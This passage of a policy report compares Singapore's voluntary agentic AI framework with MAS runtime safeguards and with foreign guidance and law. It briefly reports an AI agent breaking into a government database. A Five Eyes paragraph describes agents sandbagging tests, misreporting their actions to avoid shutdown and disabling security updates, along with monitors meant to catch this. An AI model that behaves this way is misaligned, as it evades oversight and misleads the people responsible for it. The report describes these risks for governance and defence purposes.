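The last row depends on what MAS means by "guidelines". Breaking MAS guidelines, unlike breaking one of its notices, is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS may consider an institution's compliance when assessing the institution's risk. A poor assessment can be expensive. After repeated failures of DBS's digital services, MAS required the bank to hold about S$1.6 billion of additional capital in 2023 and later barred it from making non-essential technology changes for six months. The DBS case did not involve AI guidelines, but it shows why a bank takes expectations seriously even when they carry no fine. The furniture shop has no supervisor with comparable powers.

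### Runtime safeguards for finance

MAS has also worked with financial and technology companies on the narrower problem of controlling an agent while it works. Their white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), appeared on 3 July 2026, with a revised version in October. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the safeguards have to work in real time because agents increasingly act faster than people can practically intervene.

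SAFR covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each proposed action before it happens, and what records the institution keeps. For example, a bank might let an agent refund fees of up to S$500 to the customer's own account. If the agent proposes to pay S$480 to someone with a similar name, the amount is within its limit, but the software finds that the account belongs to another customer and either refuses the payment or sends it to an employee. The software also records the proposal, the check and the outcome. This is a structural control of the kind IMDA prefers, and it would have stopped the furniture shop from paying the wrong person.

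SAFR might not have prevented the shop's leak. Fintech News Singapore reports that it is aimed at agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. A bank that checked only actions like these could still let an agent attach the wrong file to an e-mail. To prevent that, the bank would have to check every message its agents send to outsiders.

SAFR has even less legal force than MAS's guidelines. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the July paper is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a prediction of what MAS will require later. A bank that bases its controls on SAFR will probably be well prepared for an inspection, but it cannot assume that MAS will be satisfied.

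SAFR also assumes that the institution controls the agent, but a bank cannot inspect a customer's own agent. On 19 November, two weeks after the parliamentary debate on a national registry of agents, MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people not to give agents their financial login details because the safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026), in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for banks to check an agent's identity and authority. At present, a bank that receives the right password may be unable to tell whether the customer or her agent entered it. If the agent then pays a fraudster, the customer may struggle to recover the money because she gave her password away.

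### What ministers told Parliament in October

Members of Parliament asked about agents after an OpenAI agent hacked into a national healthcare database in Australia, the first known case of AI breaking into a government network. In written answers on 6 October 2026, Josephine Teo said that no Singapore agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. She called for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach", and CNA reported that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

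Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State in Teo's ministry, answered further questions the next day. Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* that he said existing guidelines and regulations, including rules on reporting incidents, apply to agents. He said that government agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, and urged private companies to "take appropriate care and responsibility". He also said that sector regulators were working with the operators of critical services, such as power and water, on safeguards that could be voluntary or mandatory.

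Existing rules do apply, but the statement covers both binding law and voluntary guidance. The furniture shop must comply with the PDPA but can choose whether to follow the agentic framework. The answer also covered attacks by other people's agents, where cybersecurity law and an organisation's ordinary defences matter more than IMDA's advice.

Neither minister announced a new law or said when the review would end. Teo said no agency had received a report of such an attack, which is mildly reassuring, but a victim may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent broke in.

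### Guidance first or binding rules

The best argument for starting with guidance is that nobody yet knows which rules would work. IMDA doubled the length of its framework within four months as companies reported what they had learned. If Parliament had passed a law in January requiring human approval for every agent action, companies would now be paying people to review requests that they would rarely reject, judging by Claude Code's testers. Amending a statute also takes longer than revising guidance. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has given a similar reason for its principles-based approach, saying that it lets institutions apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves.

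Existing law also gives companies a reason to be careful. A deployer that leaks customer data may have to pay a fine, refund customers and explain the leak to the press. These consequences may be enough to make companies guard against large, visible failures.

Negligence law is much weaker when the harm is small, widely spread or hard to notice. Suppose an AI agent overcharges 20,000 customers by S$5 each. The company gains S$100,000, but most customers will never notice, and none will pay the S$10 fee at the Small Claims Tribunals to recover S$5. A job applicant whom an agent unfairly ranks last will probably not find out either. Negligence law also applies only after someone has suffered a loss, and the victim has to prove carelessness using the company's logs, which may not exist.

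Another weakness of voluntary advice is that the companies most likely to follow it were already careful. A firm that skips testing can launch sooner and charge less than one that tests properly. The speed of agents makes this worse, because a court case two years later cannot recall payments that an agent made in a minute. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in June 2026 that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", and The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the board wants tighter controls.

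The disagreement is partly about timing, since a government can issue guidance now and legislate once it knows more. But it will learn little if companies do not have to report what goes wrong. IMDA's case studies come from volunteers, most of whom give no error rates, so after another year of case studies ministers may know no more about how often agents fail.

A sensible first step would therefore be a duty to report serious failures and keep the relevant logs, limited to agents that can make irreversible changes to outsiders' money or data. It would have to fit with the reports that companies already make to the PDPC and MAS, so that the furniture shop did not have to report the same leak twice. The duty would add some cost for small firms, but it would give the government the failure figures it needs to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile. It would leave the choice of safeguards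 to IMDA's guidance, which is easier to change than a law.

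## Reception and comparison with other countries' guidance

Singapore chose guidance ahead of legislation and promoted it as a world first. At the launch, MDDI described the framework as the "first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises" on deploying agents responsibly. Others made the claim more broadly. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the international law firm CMS, calls the framework the first to be published globally. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first to address the governance of agents at all.

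### What existed before January 2026

The shortened claim is wrong, as IMDA's own footnotes and reading lists help to show. Earlier work includes:

- **OpenAI, December 2023:** a white paper with seven practices for governing agents, such as checking that an agent suits the task, limiting its action-space, requiring approval for some actions and keeping the ability to switch it off.
- **OWASP, 2025:** several guides from a non-profit body for software security, including a catalogue of threats to agents and a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems.
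- **CSA and GovTech, 2025:** Singapore's own draft advice on securing agents and its register of agent risks.
- **The OpenID Foundation, October 2025:** a paper on managing agents' identities.
- **The World Economic Forum, November 2025:** *AI Agents in Action*, which advises organisations to classify agents by features such as autonomy and authority, and to match tests and safeguards to the risk. IMDA cites it for the distinction between action-space and autonomy.
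- **The UK's data protection regulator, early January 2026:** a report on how agents may develop and what they mean for privacy.

MDDI's original wording is easier to defend. OpenAI and the Forum are not governments, CSA and GovTech concentrated on security and technical risk, and the UK report discussed future developments rather than giving companies guidance. IMDA's framework appears to be the first government guide for organisations in general that covers responsibility, human approval, technical controls and users together. But MDDI's sentence does not limit the claim to governments, and without that limit the Forum's paper has a strong competing claim to be first.

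*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a July 2026 paper by Mubarak Raji and Masooda Bashir of the University of Illinois, goes further and says that the framework appears to be the only formal one for agents. The paper's literature review is weak support for this claim. It covered 21 peer-reviewed articles and excluded reports that had not been peer reviewed, so it would have missed most of the documents above. By July, six security agencies had also published joint guidance on agents.

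### How different groups reacted

The companies quoted at the launch praised the framework, and all of them had a commercial interest. According to Computer Weekly, Elsie Tan of Amazon Web Services argued that agents need visibility and containment built into their infrastructure, as well as human judgement. Serene Sia of Google Cloud called trust in agents a shared responsibility. April Chin of the testing company Resaro said the framework helps organisations define an agent's boundaries. Her argument is sound regardless of her commercial interest, because a tester can't tell whether an agent has exceeded its authority until the deployer has written down the limits of that authority.

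Law firms have told clients to act on the framework now. Bird & Bird advises companies to compare their agents with IMDA's risk factors, look for gaps and update their policies and training. Stephenson Harwood tells them to "prepare for compliance". The phrase is odd for voluntary guidance, but it makes more sense if a court or the PDPC later uses the framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. Lawyers also earn fees from compliance reviews. Stephenson Harwood adds that users will benefit from stronger accountability, but users cannot enforce the framework, so they will benefit only where companies follow it.

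Independent security specialists have published less about the framework itself. CrowdStrike's detailed comments, for example, were on CSA's addendum. FutureCIO's *ASEAN leaders convene to operationalise Singapore's new Model AI Governance Framework* describes an event involving Armor and Microsoft, which both sell security products. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to check one another's trustworthiness, cites IMDA's advice on identities and audit trails to support its proposal. It says the framework "requires" these, but IMDA only recommends them.

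Academics have been more interested in who the framework gives authority to. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts two approaches. In one, the laboratory that makes a model has the final say over what it may do, and in the other, the organisation that deploys it does. The paper puts Singapore much closer to the second. Giving deployers the final say suits decisions that depend on the business, such as payment limits or database access. It is less suited to dealing with hidden faults in the model, because a clinic that rents an appointment agent cannot retrain the model or inspect how the developer made it.

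Raji and Bashir argue that a poor definition of an agent can lead policymakers to the wrong rules. IMDA's working description is good enough for guidance, since a company can use the advice even if it is unsure whether its software counts as an agent. A law with fines would need a more precise definition.

*The Accountability Horizon* makes the most fundamental criticism. It argues that Singapore's framework, the EU AI Act and several others all assume that good design can make people meaningfully accountable, and it offers a mathematical proof that this assumption fails for some groups of people and agents. The argument has force if accountability means tracing each outcome to a person who could have foreseen it. But accountability can also mean that a company agrees in advance to remedy any harm its agent causes, even if nobody can say whose decision caused it. IMDA relies on both kinds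 of accountability, and the proof mainly challenges the first. Code Partners' complaint that human approval cannot keep up with thousands of agents is more pressing for most deployers.

### Industry's part in version 1.5

In version 1.5, IMDA acknowledges 62 contributors under "Industry", though a few are not companies, such as the Singapore Computer Society and the Gradient Institute. They fall roughly into three groups:

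- **Sellers of agents or the technology behind them**, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, Tencent and Workday.
- **Sellers of testing or advice**, including Resaro, Knovel, PwC and Ernst & Young.
- **Companies that mainly use agents in another business**, including DBS, OCBC, Grab and MSD.

These companies know things that a government agency would struggle to learn alone. Problems such as too many approval requests show up only when people use agents at work.

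The conflicts of interest are also clear. Companies that sell agents benefit from guidance that encourages customers to adopt them and holds those customers accountable for the results, and testing firms benefit from guidance that recommends testing. Four of the first five firms accredited under the scheme that AsiaOne reported in October (AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro) are in the acknowledgements. At least seven of the 14 case studies from outside IMDA describe products or technology that the company sells. All five further resources on testing agents come from companies that sell AI products, namely Microsoft, Anthropic, LangChain, Amazon Web Services and IBM.

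Besides its trial with Google, IMDA agreed in June to work with another contributor, Microsoft, on AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026).

There is little sign that vendors distorted the advice. Some of it goes against their interests, such as the suggestion to consider ordinary software or a different product. IMDA had also put accountability on deployers in version 1.0, before most of this feedback arrived. But outsiders cannot check this properly, because version 1.5 does not show who proposed which change. The acknowledgements may also be incomplete. Rajah & Tann Asia says that its head of technology, Rajesh Sreenivasan, contributed some of the additions, but they list neither him nor the firm. He may have contributed through another body that is listed.

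Another weakness is that the acknowledgements include no trade union or consumer association, although the Competition and Consumer Commission is among the eight government agencies listed. Their absence may help explain why job applicants fit so poorly into IMDA's two kinds of user. IMDA could fix both weaknesses by publishing the submissions it receives and inviting groups that represent people affected by agents.

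### Guidance and law elsewhere

The closest foreign equivalent is security guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of these five countries.

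The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter than IMDA's framework about which tasks agents should do. It tells organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Bank of Singapore's memo system reads clients' tax records and Terminal 3's agent runs a payroll, so neither would qualify. IMDA's framework would allow both if the company limited the agent and accepted the remaining risk. The stricter rule is safer for an organisation with a weak security team, but it rules out many of the uses that companies most want. The document also notes that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence.

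The six agencies also warn of a risk that IMDA leaves out: agents may behave differently during tests, hide their abilities or misreport what they have done to avoid a shutdown. In one of their examples, an agent that must keep a system running as long as possible disables security updates because they require a restart. Their remedies include monitors that compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions, and several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

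America's standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage than Singapore in its work on agents. In February 2026, it proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by 2 April (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, according to Pillsbury.

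The EU AI Act is binding law, but it was not written with agents in mind. It covers them as it covers other AI systems, and its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. In 2026, the EU moved to postpone these duties from August of that year to December 2027.

European data protection authorities have focused on how existing privacy law applies to agents. Spain's authority published guidance in February 2026 that covers topics such as what agents keep in memory. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists a note on agents and data protection from France's authority, the CNIL. Neither document creates new duties, but both authorities can fine companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK regulator has similar powers under British law.

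South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the day Teo launched Singapore's framework. Unlike the framework, the Act has no special rules for agents. Its duties fall mainly on companies that develop or offer AI, not on businesses that only use it.

| | Binding | Addressed to | Human approval | Agent identity | Testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore (IMDA)** | No | Organisations that deploy agents | At high-stakes, irreversible or unusual steps | Unique, and linked to someone responsible | Whole workflow, before and after launch | None |
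| **Five Eyes agencies, including CISA** | No | Developers, vendors and operators | Before high-impact actions | Fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged action | Attack simulations, and tests at different levels of autonomy | None |
| **US (NIST)** | No, a draft for comment | Organisations that build or use agents | No recommendations yet | The main subject | A planned demonstration of identity standards | None |
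| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Providers and deployers | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems | No rule specific to agents | Providers must test high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches |
| **Spain and France** | GDPR is; the guidance is not | Organisations that handle personal data | A right to human intervention in significant automated decisions | No rule specific to agents | Regular tests of security measures | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
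| **UK** | Data protection law is; the report is not | Organisations that handle personal data | A similar right to human intervention | No rule specific to agents | Regular tests of security measures | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| **South Korea** | Yes | Mainly companies that develop or offer AI | Human oversight of high-impact AI | No rule specific to agents | A risk management plan for high-impact AI | 30 million won, about US$20,000 |

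For the fines based on turnover, the limit is normally whichever figure is higher.

In the EU, an agent that ranks job applicants and rejects the lowest half would be a high-risk system. Once the duties for such systems apply, the vendor will have to design the agent so that people can override it and stay alert to automation bias. An employer that buys the agent will have to keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. GDPR already restricts rejections that no person has considered.

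That restriction may still apply if the employer adds a recruiter who follows the ranking. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that recruiters almost always accept might count as an automated decision. Measuring how often reviewers override an agent, as IMDA advises, would help a European employer find out whether it has this problem.

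In South Korea, recruitment is a high-impact use, so the vendor would need a risk management plan and human oversight. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is small for a large company. In late 2026, the practical difference from Singapore's voluntary approach is therefore smaller than one might expect from a binding law, though Korean officials can still investigate and order corrections.

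If the same company had an agent that ordered office supplies and it paid S$40,000 to a fake supplier, the EU's high-risk duties would not apply, because buying office supplies is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Data protection law would matter only if personal data were involved. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies both give detailed advice that could have prevented the payment, including narrow permissions and approval for large transfers, but neither can punish a company for ignoring it.

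Europe therefore has enforceable rules for the applicant's problem but few rules on agents for the supplier's, while Singapore has advice for both. A company that operates in both places could use IMDA's framework to organise its daily controls, but it would still need to check separately that it complies with European law. Following the framework would not, for instance, produce the technical documentation that the EU requires for high-risk systems.

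### Singapore's work in ASEAN

Singapore can probably influence other countries most through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, IMDA chairs the group that coordinates the region's work on AI and led the development of the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, published in February 2024. That guide covers the same four areas as Singapore's 2020 framework. Singapore published its framework for generative AI in May 2024, and ASEAN followed with a generative AI guide in January 2025.

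There is no sign yet of an ASEAN guide on agents, though one would be the natural next step. At their January meeting, the region's digital ministers noted the working group's progress (ASEAN, 2026). The two Singapore-led texts they endorsed were about scams and undersea cables, according to MDDI's *Singapore Contributes Regional Anti-Scam Guide and Enhanced Cable Guidelines* (2026).

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and Teo plans to use the opportunity to align the region's approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). In November, Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore would promote international standards and common tools for testing agents, AsiaOne reported. Shared tests may be more useful than another guide, because a buyer in Jakarta could use the results of a vendor's tests in Singapore without repeating all the work. ASEAN's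 existing AI guides are voluntary, so even a successful agreement would probably leave each government to decide whether to require anything.

### Evidence of influence and uptake

The framework's clearest influence so far is inside Singapore. IMDA followed it with a testing kit, and GovTech's register of government agents fits the framework's advice on identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats IMDA's four kinds of checkpoint and presents them alongside the EU's rules on human oversight and a Chinese research report on standards for agent safety. This shows researchers are using the framework, though the document also originated in Singapore.

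Academic papers from outside Singapore also cite the framework. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, discusses the framework's advice on how deployers should divide responsibility with outside suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect. However, there is no clear evidence that a foreign government has borrowed from the framework. The Five Eyes agencies' guidance also recommends least privilege, gradual rollout and approval for actions that are hard to reverse, but these ideas are older than both documents, so the similarity doesn't show that one influenced the other.

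In 2023, IMDA and NIST published a mapping between Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which showed companies which parts of one met the aims of the other. Version 1.5 of the agentic AI framework contains no such mapping for agents. Adding one would help multinationals avoid doing the same risk assessment twice and give foreign companies a practical reason to use the framework.

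Evidence that companies have adopted the framework is weaker than the publicity suggests. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the case studies show how organisations have "operationalised" the framework. But at least three of them, from Google, GovTech and Bank of Singapore, describe work that began in 2025, before the framework was released in January. These organisations may have changed their safeguards since then, but the case studies do not identify any change that the framework caused. The case studies are better evidence that IMDA collected sensible existing practices.

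Companies do not have to report whether they follow the framework, so nobody knows how many do. Researchers could survey deployers about which safeguards they added after reading it. Tenders and contracts that require vendors to follow particular recommendations would be stronger evidence of adoption, because vendors would lose business or face a claim if they did not comply.
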